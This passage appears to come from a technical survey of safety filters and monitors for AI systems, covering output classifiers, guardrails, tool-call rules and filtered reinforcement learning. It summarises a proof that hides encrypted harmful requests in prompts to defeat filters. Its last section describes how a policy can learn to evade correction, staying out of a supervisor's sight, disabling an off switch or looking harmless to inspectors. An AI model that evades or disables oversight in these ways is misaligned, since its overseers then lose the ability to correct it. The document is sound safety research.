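Choosing the highest-scoring accepted answer can make an unsafe result more likely even when unsafe answers don't always score higher than safe ones. In a simulation by Wachi and colleagues, 39 per cent of answers were safe and accepted, 1 per cent were unsafe and accepted, and the filter rejected the rest. The unsafe answers had lower true rewards, but the reward model's errors were five times as large for them. With one candidate, 2.3 per cent of the returned answers were unsafe, and with 8,192 candidates, 99.96 per cent were. When the system chose at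 random among the accepted answers, the rate stayed near 2.3 per cent.

The effect was smaller with real models. Wachi and colleagues used 714 test prompts designed to elicit harmful answers and drew 256 answers to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Llama Guard 3, a safety model from Meta, filtered the answers, and a separate classifier judged the ones the system returned. With the Beaver reward model, the share of unsafe answers rose from 9.1 per cent at N = 1 to 13.4 per cent at N = 256, but with Skywork it fell to 6.8 per cent.

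Both reward models ranked the same candidates after the same filtering, so the difference came from the ranking. At N = 256, only 1.6 per cent of selections were unsafe because no safe answer had passed the filter. In the other unsafe selections, an unsafe answer had outscored a safe one. A filter's error rate on single answers does not predict how safe the system's returned answers will be, so teams should measure the safety of those answers at the N they intend to use.

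A limit on how strongly the selection favours particular answers gives a bound that holds for every N. Let κ be the share of accepted answers that are unsafe, and let C be the average factor by which selection raises the probability of the answers it returns. Wachi and colleagues prove that

share of unsafe answers returned ≤ κ + √((C − 1)κ(1 − κ))

With κ = 2.5 per cent, the bound is 18 per cent for C = 2 and 7.4 per cent for C = 1.1. At C = 1, the system chooses at random among the accepted answers, and the share equals κ. Limiting C reduces the harm a bad reward model can do, but also the benefit of a good one. With Skywork, a method that limits C returned unsafe answers in 8.7 per cent of cases, more than ordinary selection. If any acceptable answer will do, the system can return the first one that passes the filter, which avoids the problem and saves computation.

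### Stopping a reply in progress

Public chatbots usually show a reply while the model is still writing it, so they cannot wait for 256 complete answers. They can instead run a classifier alongside the model and cut the reply off if the harmfulness score passes a threshold. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes such a system for its Claude models, with one classifier checking the prompt and another checking the reply. In tests, the classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model.

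Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, present a cheaper successor. It looks for content that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Every exchange gets a cheap check, and only suspicious ones get a more expensive second check:

1. A probe checks the exchange as the model writes. The probe is a weighted sum of the hidden states that the model computes anyway, so it costs almost nothing. For a 27-billion-parameter model, it takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with some 8 billion for a separate small language model.
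2. The system averages the probe's scores over recent tokens, so that one odd word does not trigger an alarm.
3. If the average passes a threshold, a separate classifier, itself a language model, examines the prompt and the reply so far.
4. The system adds the two scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. If the total is too high, the system blocks the rest of the reply.

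An alarm from the probe leads to a second check rather than a refusal, so the probe's threshold can be low. In a month-long trial on real traffic, with the system running in the background and not blocking anything, the probe passed about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05 per cent. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been harmful, so the rate of false refusals would have been at most 0.05 per cent.

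The table compares four designs that Cunningham and colleagues built. Computation is measured relative to a system with separate classifiers for prompt and reply. The last column shows results from paid testers who tried to break each design.

| Design | Added computation | Traffic refused | Serious weaknesses per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100% | 0.073% | 1.9 |
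| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 0.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.9 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.5 |

The last design adds less than 1 per cent to the compute needed to run the model, assuming the separate classifiers add about 24 per cent, as they did in the 2025 version. Its security figure is based on a single weakness found in about 198,000 attempts, so it is uncertain whether this design is more secure than the two above it. Combining the probe with the classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. Two separate classifiers agreed more often, and combining them helped less.

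Training a probe for unfinished text is difficult because the labels apply to whole exchanges, but a harmful reply may open with a harmless sentence. BarrierSteer left this problem unsolved. Cunningham and colleagues give most weight in training to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. The probe can then rate the opening as harmless without a penalty, while training heavily penalizes a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless reply.

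The system has no fallback policy except to stop. This is reasonable for weapons questions, since a missing answer harms nobody.

### Recovery in place of refusal

An agent that steers a car or manages a purchase may already be heading for harm when the monitor intervenes, and then refusing to act can make matters worse. Pandya and colleagues therefore train the monitor and the fallback policy together:

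1. Express the limit as a margin measured on outcomes, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, or the budget minus the total in the shopping cart.
2. Let a language model act in a simulator, and record the margins that follow from its actions.
3. Train it to estimate, for each possible action, the smallest margin that would follow if it then did its best to stay safe. This is the safety value from reachability, learned from text descriptions of the situation.
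4. In operation, pass the base policy's action if the estimate is positive. Otherwise, generate an action with a high estimate.

The same network evaluates the proposal and supplies the replacement, so the monitor learns which situations this particular fallback can still make safe. For replies that people will read, the system combines the estimates with the base model's token scores to keep the language fluent.

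Pandya and colleagues compared fallback policies by letting each one steer a simulated car for the whole trip. The car had to pass obstacles and stay on the road, guided only by a written description of its position and surroundings.

| Fallback policy | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Computed from exact positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Trained on outcomes | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on a language model's opinion of each action | 44.4% | 55.6% |
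| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no special training | 39.5% | 59.4% |

The policy trained on outcomes used a model with only a billion parameters. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better without special training. The third row is more informative, because developers often train on another model's judgements when they have no simulator.

The monitor overestimated how often its fallback could recover. It correctly passed 99 per cent of the actions that the fallback could recover from, but caught only 56 per cent of those that the fallback could not.

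Pandya and colleagues then used the guardrail to correct three other language models of different sizes. For each model, the car reached its goal more often with this guardrail than with any other tested. The car crashed least often with a guardrail that could only stop, but this was because the simulation ended whenever that guardrail intervened. With it, the car reached its goal no more often than without a guardrail.

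**Shopping.** The agent had to bring a cart under a $50 budget before checkout and could remove at most five items. An agent that removes cheap items first may run out of removals with expensive ones still in the cart. The trained guardrail succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. The guardrail's model succeeded from five before it was trained. A difference of two carts out of eight is weak evidence.

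In the driver-assistance setting, the guardrail could only give advice, and another language model played the driver. In one version, the driver followed only advice that sounded urgent.

| Driver | Arrived alone | Arrived with advice | Failed alone | Failed with advice | Steps with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 44.9% | 64.2% | 54.7% | 25.4% | 62.1% |
| Heeds only urgent advice | 26.4% | 41.6% | 67.8% | 57.1% | 72.4% |

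For the second driver, the guardrail learned to stress the danger and put the recommended action in capital letters. But Pandya and colleagues gave it the correct action each time, so the experiment shows how well it persuaded a simulated driver, not whether it could work out the correct action itself. Whether real drivers would respond the same way is unknown.

The training requires a simulator that reports harm reliably, which many office and web tasks lack. The limit is also fixed during training, so a user with a different requirement may need a new guardrail.

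### Rules for tool calls

Agents usually act through tools, such as functions that send an email, run a program or transfer money. A tool call has a name and definite arguments, so ordinary code can check it before it runs. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, offer a small language for such checks. Each rule names an event, a condition and a response. For bank transfers, a rule might read:

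- **Event:** the agent is about to make a transfer.
- **Condition:** the recipient is not a family member.
- **Response:** ask the user to confirm.

A rule can also stop the agent, run a prepared action instead, or have the language model reconsider. With handwritten rules, the system stopped over 90 per cent of unsafe program runs in a test of coding agents. It also removed every hazardous action in a set of household-robot tasks and every traffic violation in a set of driving scenarios. The checks took milliseconds.

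These results depend on the rules covering the hazards in the test. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules for the household robot, about 96 per cent of the actions flagged by the rules were hazardous, but the rules missed 29 per cent of the hazards. The rules it wrote for driving prevented violations in five of eight scenarios.

The conditions need to be written as carefully as any other constraint. A rule that requires confirmation for transfers above $50 will allow three transfers of $40 without confirmation unless it also tracks the total. Schneider's requirement of complete mediation also applies here, because an agent that can reach the bank's website through a browser can bypass a rule on the transfer function.

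Some rules exist only in prose. *VIGIL* (2026) checks whether agents follow skills, which are written instructions for a type of task. In one case, an agent overwrote an existing file even though the skill prohibited it. VIGIL uses a language model to translate the instructions into logical conditions, and a solver then checks the agent's actions against them. This took an average of 4.38 seconds per run, with translation taking 92.5 per cent of the time. An operator can store and reuse the translation, but any error in it would then recur in every run.

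Where no rule fits, a second language model can judge each step. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) executes a tool call, refuses it or asks the user a question. Its check added 1.57 seconds per step to the agent's own 3.75 seconds. Llama Guard 3 took 0.15 seconds but returned only "safe" or "unsafe", so a person would have to work out the reason.

Checking an agent's actions takes extra computation, and so does revising its plan after each blocked action. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) reports that agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens when a verifier checked their tool calls against a policy.

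### The limit on filtering text

A program can look up who will receive a transfer, but determining whether a text will lead to harm is harder. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that in some cases no efficient filter can do this.

Their main theorem concerns filters that check prompts. For any source of harmless prompts that is varied enough, there is a language model, and a source of prompts that make it produce harmful output, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

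The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Someone can create such a puzzle quickly, but nobody can solve it without a set amount of computation, even with many processors. In the standard example, the solver repeatedly squares a number and keeps only the remainder after dividing by n, where n is the product of two secret primes.

Suppose the task is to square 2 ten times modulo n = 77. A solver has to go through all ten steps: 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16. The puzzle's maker knows that 77 = 7 × 11 and can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024. Dividing 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 leaves a remainder of 4, and 2⁴ is 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and billions of squarings, the shortcut still takes moments, while the full calculation takes as long as the maker chose.

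In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key, and hides it in the wording of an innocent-looking prompt. Since people can phrase a harmless request in many ways, its wording always contains some randomness, and the encrypted request looks like part of that randomness. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and decrypt the request, but the filter does not.

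Ball and colleagues prove related results under other assumptions. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. A computation runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

| What the filter checks | Assumption | Filters that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Time-lock puzzles | Those much faster than the model |
| Prompts, if the model and the attacker share a secret key | One-way functions | All that run in polynomial time |
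| Prompts, if the model has a public key | Public-key encryption | All that run in polynomial time |
| Outputs | Time-lock puzzles | Efficient ones, even if slower than the model |

The result on outputs assumes that neither the model nor the filter can consult the true measure of harm, as happens when the harm appears only after someone acts on the text. Letting the filter rewrite prompts does not solve the problem either. Ball and colleagues show that if a watermark, a hidden statistical mark in a text, can survive a certain kind of editing, so can a harmful request.

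These theorems establish that such models exist, but they don't estimate the share of harmful texts that today's filters miss. The model in the proof is also contrived, since it looks for hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds. Ball and colleagues accept this but point out that weaknesses once thought artificial have led to real losses. In 2016, thieves stole more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network by exploiting a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical.

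The results leave three options open:

- **A filter with access to the model's internals.** The theorems cover filters that can only query the model. The probe in Anthropic's system uses hidden states, so it falls outside them, although this does not prove that it catches everything.
- **A filter as powerful as the model.** The main theorem does not apply to it. But someone then has to make sure that the filter itself is safe, and if they can, they might as well use it in place of the model.
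- **A constraint that is easy to check.** Ball and colleagues note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognize.

The last option is the most useful for agents, because many of their limits concern outcomes. If the shop's software refuses any order above $50, no prompt can get a $120 order through, however well someone has hidden the request. The filter can block the order regardless of why the agent placed it, provided the filter has the correct total and controls every way of placing an order.

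| Constraint | What decides it | What a filter can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| The order costs at most $50 | A sum | It holds for every order that passes through the filter |
| The recipient is on an approved list | A lookup | It holds if the list is correct |
| The car does not hit anything | A physical model and sensors | It holds within the stated error bounds |
| The reply does not help anyone build a weapon | A classifier's estimate | A measured error rate on the kinds of text tested |

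A designer should therefore express as much of a constraint as possible as outcomes that a program can check. "Do not leak customer data" is a constraint on meaning, but a program can check part of it if the agent has no access to the customer database or can send messages only to addresses inside the company.

Some harms are hard to prevent this way. Ball and colleagues give the example of an AI system that writes a complex cost-cutting plan for a business and subtly recommends excluding clients with certain characteristics. Each step might comply with rules about spending or file access. The company could compare its client list before and after carrying out the plan, but by then it would already have turned those clients away.

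## Training the policy with the filter in place

The filters described so far take the base policy as given. A team that trains its own policy can also choose when the filter comes in:

- Train without the filter and add it at deployment.
- Train with the filter and deploy with the same one.
- Train with the filter and remove it afterwards.

Training a policy with the filter in place can greatly affect its performance. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) tested this on a simulated quadrotor following a figure-eight, with a maximum score of 250. A policy trained without a filter scored 222 on its own, but violated the constraints, and 200 with a filter correcting it. The best policy trained with the filter scored 214 when the filter was kept and 31 when it was removed.

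### The optimality theorem

Oh and colleagues prove that a filter need not limit how good a policy can become in the long run, although engineers often expect it to because it restricts what the policy can try. They treat the filter as part of the environment. When the policy proposes action a in state s, the filter executes φ(s, a), and the policy receives the resulting reward and next state. An ordinary learning algorithm can train in this filtered environment without any information about the filter.

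The theorem requires a perfect filter, which returns only safe actions and leaves every safe proposal unchanged. If a policy's expected reward in the filtered environment is within ε of the highest achievable there, then its expected reward when deployed with the same filter is within ε of that of the best policy that never risks a failure.

The proof compares two equations for V(s), the highest expected total reward from state s on. In the filtered environment,

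V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(next state)] }

Here r is the reward, γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight, and E is the average over the possible next states. For the best safe policy,

V(s) = max over safe a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(next state)] }

The outputs of φ(s, a) over all actions a are exactly the safe actions, so both maxima cover the same options. Each equation has only one bounded solution, so the two values are equal. The training rewards also came from the executed actions, so the filtered policy receives the same rewards at deployment.

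Suppose a car can speed up, hold its speed or brake, for total rewards of 12, 10 and 4, and only speeding up is unsafe. If the filter replaces speeding up with braking, the policy gets 4, 10 and 4 for proposing these actions, so it can still earn 10, the highest reward for a safe action. If an overcautious filter also replaces holding speed with braking, the policy gets 4 whatever it proposes.

### Where the assumptions fail

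Few filters are perfect. If the filter rejects some safe actions, then by the same argument training finds the best policy the filter permits, which may be much worse than the best safe policy. If it passes some unsafe actions, the policy may learn to use them whenever they earn more reward.

Every training run must start in the safe set, so the starting state must be checked at each reset. The environment, the rewards and the filter must also stay the same over time. In *FAITH* (2026), the filter learns alongside the task policy, so the policy trains in an environment that keeps changing. A filter with memory causes a similar problem. For example, a predictive filter that falls back on its last plan can return different actions in the same state. The designer can fix this by including the stored plan in the state the policy receives.

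The learning algorithm must find a nearly optimal policy. Convergence proofs exist for simple cases, such as a table with one entry for each state-action pair, but usually not for large neural networks. The theorem also gives no upper bound on training time.

Deployment must use the same filter as training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) treats this as critical because its robots learn during training which strategies avoid unnecessary overrides. If engineers later retune the filter, even if it remains safe, the policy has to act in an environment it has not trained in.

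### Tests in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the approach on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated benchmarks. In the Goal task, a small wheeled robot drives to a target while avoiding four pillars and a surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast around a circle inside a walled square. They trained policies with two filters. One simulated a learned fallback policy for up to 100 steps and passed a proposed action only if the robot would come almost to rest. The other relied on a learned safety value.

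Two baselines had no filter. They were soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm whose runs ended at the first violation, and constrained policy optimization, which limits the expected cost of violations. Each method ran with five random seeds, and the comparison covers 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

The filter with the simulated fallback had no violations on either task. The learned value filter had some, but fewer than either baseline. On Goal, both filtered policies matched soft actor-critic, while constrained policy optimization needed far more training to catch up. On Circle, the policy trained with the simulated fallback learned fastest and earned clearly more reward than the others. Oh and colleagues suggest that an unfiltered learner runs into the wall when it tries to go fast, and that the filter prevents many of these wasted attempts.

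These figures leave out the training needed to build the filters. Training the fallback policy and its safety value took 2 million steps, 13 to 20 times as many as the task policy received, and the violation counts exclude any failures in that phase. A team can use one filter for many tasks without repeating this training, as long as the environment and the definition of failure stay the same. The value filter's results are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried several thresholds and kept the best.

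### Action aliasing

Even if a perfect filter leaves the best achievable reward unchanged, it can make the best policy harder to find. For example, the robot on a line from the section on certificates may be at a point where the filter allows velocities up to 0.4. The filter cuts proposals of 0.5 and 5 to 0.4, so both lead to the same next position and earn the same reward. This is called action aliasing. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) analyse it in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* for filters that move an action to the nearest safe one.

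Suppose the ideal velocity is 0.2 and the reward is −(v − 0.2)², where v is the executed velocity. If the policy proposes 5, the filter reduces it to 0.4 and the policy earns −0.04. Proposals of 4.9 and 5.1 earn the same reward, so the policy can't learn from small changes that a much lower velocity would be better. If the ideal velocity were 0.4 or more, this aliasing would not reduce the reward while the filter stayed in place, because every proposal above 0.4 would produce the best safe action.

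Many learning algorithms train two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the total future reward of an action. For an actor that always proposes the same action in a given state, each update follows the slope of the critic's estimate. How aliasing affects this slope depends on where the designer puts the filter.

If the filter is part of the environment, the critic scores the proposed action. All proposals above 0.4 have the same true value, so an accurate critic has zero slope there.

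If the filter is part of the policy, the critic scores the executed action. The critic's slope at 0.4 is −0.4, which correctly points towards lower velocities. But by the chain rule, the update multiplies this slope by the rate at which the filter's output changes with the proposal. For proposals above 0.4, the output does not change, so the product is zero.

When an action has several variables, the policy loses information only in the direction of the filter's correction. If the robot can also move sideways, the filter turns both (0.5, 0.1) and (5, 0.1) into (0.4, 0.1), and the policy can still learn whether 0.1 is a good sideways velocity. At a corner where two limits meet, the policy can lose information in both directions.

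Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two designs have the same best achievable reward, but training can proceed differently in each. A learned critic is never perfectly flat, and its errors may happen to push the policy back towards the safe actions, whereas the filter's derivative is always zero.

Both designs produce identical updates for a common group of algorithms that draw actions at random and use a critic that scores only states. Random proposals also weaken aliasing if some of them are safe. A policy centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2 proposes an action below 0.4 about three times in ten, but one centred on 5 with the same standard deviation practically never does.

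### Penalizing corrections

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the size of the correction:

penalty = w × (proposed action − executed action)²

With w = 1, the penalty is 0.1² = 0.01 for a proposal of 0.5 and 4.6² = 21.16 for a proposal of 5. The policy can now reduce its penalty by lowering its proposals towards 0.4, and once they are in the safe range, the task reward can move them to 0.2. A fixed penalty for each intervention would be the same for 0.5 and 5.

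The weight w depends on the units. If the designer measures velocity in centimetres per second instead of metres, a correction of 0.1 becomes 10, and its penalty rises from 0.01 to 100. It helps to divide each action variable by its range before choosing w.

A penalty can also change what the policy learns to do, unless the policy can avoid the penalty by proposing exactly the corrected action. Suppose the robot should go as fast as it can, and half of the policy's proposals are 0.1 above its target and half are 0.1 below. Without a penalty, the policy can target 0.5, and the robot always moves at the limit of 0.4. With w = 1, a target of 0.5 is still best. With w = 10, the best target is 0.35. Half of the proposals are then 0.25 and the other half are 0.45, which the filter cuts to 0.4, so the average velocity falls to 0.325.

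If the filter is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward cannot fix the zero derivative. Designers instead add the squared size of the correction to the policy's training loss. This term moves proposals only as far as the limit, and it does not account for corrections at later steps. Markgraf and colleagues therefore propose a second critic, called a penalty critic, to estimate all the future penalties that would follow a proposal.

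A policy trained by imitation learns from recorded examples and has no reward to adjust. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) alternates between training steps that improve the policy's task performance and steps that move its outputs towards the actions the filter would have returned. If the policy outputs 0.6 and the filter would return 0.4, the training target is 0.4. The designer does not need to combine safety and performance into a single score.

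### What penalties did in four tasks

Markgraf and colleagues compared the designs on balancing a pendulum, balancing a quadrotor, steering past obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. They tried penalty weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. The table shows average returns for an algorithm that does not propose actions at random during deployment, using the best weight for each remedy. Values closer to zero are better.

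| Task | Filter in environment | with reward penalty | Filter in policy | with distance loss | with penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, putting the filter in the environment worked better in three of the four tasks. With the policy-side remedies, putting it in the policy worked as well, but training took 3.6 to 12.5 times as long because the program had to differentiate through the filter's optimization. Returns varied widely between runs, so small differences in the table mean little.

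In the pendulum and building tasks, the reward penalty lowered the return at every weight tested. With w = 1 in the building task, the filter's interventions fell from 17 per run to none, but the return also fell, from −16.1 to −23.1, so fewer interventions do not prove that a policy is better.

Results with a second algorithm, which learns from random proposals, were just as mixed. On the pendulum, a penalty with w = 0.5 raised the return from −177 to −25. In the obstacle task, where the best path runs close to the limits, a penalty with w = 2 lowered the return from −19 to −56 and made the filter intervene more often.

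### Filtering a quadrotor's training

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues studied three changes to training: filtering the actions, penalizing corrections and starting every run from a safe state. To find a safe start, the program draws a random state and checks whether a predictive safety filter can find a safe plan from there. If the filter can't, the program draws again.

When the filter changes an action, the learning algorithm determines whether the proposed action or the executed one can be recorded for training. Suppose the policy proposes 5 and the filter executes 0.4. An algorithm that learns only from its current policy's choices has to record 5, together with the reward and next state that followed from 0.4. An algorithm that can learn from other policies' data may record 0.4 instead, treating the filter as an expert.

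The quadrotor had to fly a figure-eight whose outer edges lay slightly beyond its position limits, so perfect tracking would have violated those limits. In *Improving Safety Filter Integration for Enhanced Reinforcement Learning in Robotics*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig report scores for every combination of the three changes, measured in flights with the filter on.

| Filtered actions | Penalty | Safe starts | Score | Training steps in violation |
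|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 200 | 82.8% |
| no | yes | no | 210 | 71.6% |
| no | no | yes | 213 | 73.3% |
| no | yes | yes | 211 | 67.4% |
| yes | no | no | 206 | 8.3% |
| yes | yes | no | 209 | 8.4% |
| yes | no | yes | 211 | 0.23% |
| yes | yes | yes | 214 | 0.22% |

Filtering clearly reduced violations during training, and safe starts removed most of the rest. The last 0.2 per cent remained because the filter used soft constraints, which permit small violations. The effect on the final score is much less certain, because the scores have standard deviations of 13 to 17 and safe starts alone did about as well as all three changes together.

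The policies trained with filtered actions and safe starts passed a score of 200 in 40 per cent of the steps that ordinary training needed. But with all three changes, each step took five times as long to compute, so a team that trains in a fast simulator may not save any time. In a slower simulator that also ran the drone's own software, the filter added only about 14 per cent to the time for each step. Fewer steps and fewer violations matter more on a physical robot, where every trial takes time and a crash causes damage.

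In flights with a real quadrotor, where the maximum score was 375, a policy trained with all three changes scored 316, and one trained in the ordinary way scored 264. A third policy, trained without a filter but with a fixed penalty for each violation, scored 312. The penalty alone produced nearly all of the improvement on this simpler task, but 14 per cent of that policy's training steps broke the limits, compared with 6 per cent for the filtered policy.

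### Removing the filter after training

Some robots cannot run the filter they trained with because it needs more computing power or more accurate sensing than they have. *Safety Filtering While Training* shows that the effect of removing the filter depends strongly on the penalty.

| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, w = 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
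| Filter, w = 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, w = 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, w = 100 | 202 | 202 |

With a small penalty, the policy had come to depend on the filter, like a robot that proposes a speed of 5 because the filter always reduces it to 0.4. With a penalty weight of w = 10, the policy tracked the path as well on average without the filter as with it, but its scores varied much more without it. These scores measure only tracking, and every policy broke the limits when it flew without a filter, although higher weights led to fewer violations.

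CBF-RL, a method by Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, aims from the start at a policy that needs no filter. During training, a control barrier function corrects the policy's actions, and a safety term in the reward teaches the policy to propose acceptable ones. The term adds two penalties, one for the amount by which the proposal misses the barrier condition and one of at most 1 for its distance from the corrected action:

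safety term = −(shortfall) + e^(−distance²/σ²) − 1

For the robot on the line with σ = 0.5, a proposal of 0.5 falls short by 0.1 and receives about −0.14, while a proposal of 5 falls short by 4.6 and receives −5.6. The term grows more slowly than a squared penalty, so a few extreme proposals are less likely to dominate training.

Yang and colleagues tested four ways of training a simulated robot to reach a goal among obstacles. The table shows how often the robot succeeded in 1,000 random layouts.

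| Training | Deployed with filter | Deployed without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety term only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed after training, a policy trained with the filter but no safety term in its reward did worse than one that had never had a filter. Almost all of the safety that remained came from the reward, since training with the safety term alone did nearly as well as training with both. The filter mainly prevented collisions during training. It also seems to have helped when the researchers trained and tested with random disturbances to the robot's motion, where policies trained with both succeeded in 91.7 per cent of layouts and those trained with the safety term alone in 87.6 per cent. Even for the best policy, removing the filter raised the share of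 unsuccessful runs from 1 to about 7 per cent.

The researchers also trained a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. Without a filter at deployment, the robot steered around obstacles when commanded to walk into them and climbed 30-centimetre steps on which a conventionally trained policy stumbled. These were demonstrations, without a measured failure rate.

An earlier method, SAILR, reaches for the same aim by ending the run. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, describe it as follows:

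1. Estimate the probability of failure if the system takes the proposed action and the fallback policy then takes over. Estimate it again for the case in which the fallback policy acts at once.
2. If the difference exceeds a threshold, let the fallback policy take over and bring the system to safety. With estimates of 10 and 2 per cent and a threshold of 5 percentage points, it would take over.
3. In the training data, record that the run ended at that point with a reward of −1.

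All other rewards are zero or more, so the policy reduces its total reward by triggering an intervention. It also receives no reward for the fallback policy's actions. In simulated robot tasks, the method had far fewer unsafe training runs than standard methods, and its policies performed well without the intervention mechanism.

### What guarantee remains without the filter

The safety proof for a filtered system relies on the filter replacing every unacceptable action, so it no longer applies once the filter is removed, even if the filter rarely intervened by the end of training. Yang and colleagues prove a bound on how far the barrier can fall when a simulator moves in discrete steps, but it too applies only to actions that meet the barrier condition, which an unfiltered policy may violate.

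Wagener and colleagues do prove a bound for the policy without the filter:

probability of failure ≤ the fallback policy's probability of failure + ε

Here ε is the amount by which the policy's expected total reward falls short of the best possible in the modified training problem. The bound can be weak. If each step earns up to 1 and γ = 0.99, the total can reach 100, yet a policy that falls short by only 0.05 could still fail 5 percentage points more often than the fallback policy. Nobody knows ε in practice, because that requires knowing the best possible total. The bound also discounts later failures, so a failure at step 100 counts only about 37 per cent as much as one at the start.

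The method can also reduce performance. The learned policy's total reward is at most 2P/(1 − γ) + ε below that of any other policy, such as the best safe one, where P is the probability that the other policy would trigger an intervention. With γ = 0.99, a P of 1 per cent allows a loss of 2 out of a possible 100, and a P of 50 per cent allows a loss of all 100, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

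Evidence that a trained policy is safe without the filter usually comes from test runs without it, and is useful only if deployment resembles those tests. For a system with few state variables, it may also be possible to verify that the policy itself meets the barrier condition throughout the safe set.

### An order of choices

1. **Plan to keep the filter at deployment.** If it is too slow, look for a cheaper one, such as a formula or a lookup table, before training starts. The policy can then train with the filter it will have.

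2. **If the policy already exists, add the filter and measure the loss.** Compare the task reward with and without the filter. If the difference is small, retraining may not be worth the cost.

3. **Otherwise, train with the filter as part of the environment.** Use the same settings as at deployment, start every run in the safe set, and record the proposed action if the algorithm learns only from its own choices. This works with any standard algorithm.

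4. **Begin without a penalty.** Log how far the proposals are from the executed actions. If they drift far outside the safe range, or learning stalls there, add a squared penalty and try several weights. Choose the weight by the task reward with the filter on, leaving out the penalty, and don't choose it by the number of interventions.

5. **Put the filter inside the policy only if the results are still poor.** It is worth trying when the algorithm does not rely on random proposals and the extra computation is affordable. Include a distance loss or a penalty critic from the start.

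6. **Remove the filter only if the system cannot run one.** Train with both the filter and a safety term in the reward, then test without the filter under the disturbances and sensor errors expected in use. Report the measured failure rate, because the guarantee that held during training does not carry over.

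## How a policy responds to being overridden

A policy that trains while a filter overrides it can adapt to the overrides. It may start braking earlier so that the filter does not need to step in, which is usually what the designer wants. It may also learn to avoid the places where the filter works, or to switch it off. Some algorithms instead train the policy as though the filter did not exist. The outcome depends on how the algorithm computes its updates and on which action the training data record.

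### A model of overridden actions

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) adds to the standard model of reinforcement learning a rule P(a | π, s), which gives the probability that the system executes action a in state s when the policy is π. Without overrides, this is the policy's probability for a. If a filter masks some actions, the rule gives them a probability of zero and rescales the others.

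The rule depends on the whole policy, not only on the action it proposes, so the rule can describe a supervisor who tests the policy in simulation before letting it act. It also covers unintended changes, such as a damaged motor that no longer carries out some commands.

If overrides reduce the reward, a learning algorithm may favour policies that avoid them. Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways:

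- With an **adversarial state incentive**, the algorithm favours policies that steer towards states with less correction. The policy might stay out of the supervisor's sight or disable an off switch in advance.
- With an **adversarial policy incentive**, it favours policies that do not trigger a correction in the present state. The policy might propose a different action, or its network might look harmless to a supervisor who inspects it.

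The word "adversarial" describes the effect on the override and does not imply a hostile motive. A car that slows down well before a bend, so that its safety filter doesn't have to brake, is also moving towards states where it is corrected less. The incentive to avoid correction becomes dangerous when the policy's actions can weaken the override itself.

### What the update rules leave out

Q-learning and Sarsa are standard algorithms that estimate Q(s, a), the total reward expected after executing action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate towards the reward r plus γ times the value of the next state s′. Sarsa has two versions when the executed action can differ from the chosen one.

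| Algorithm | Target for Q(s, a) |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′ |
| Virtual Sarsa | r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is drawn from the policy |
| Empirical Sarsa | r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the system executes next |

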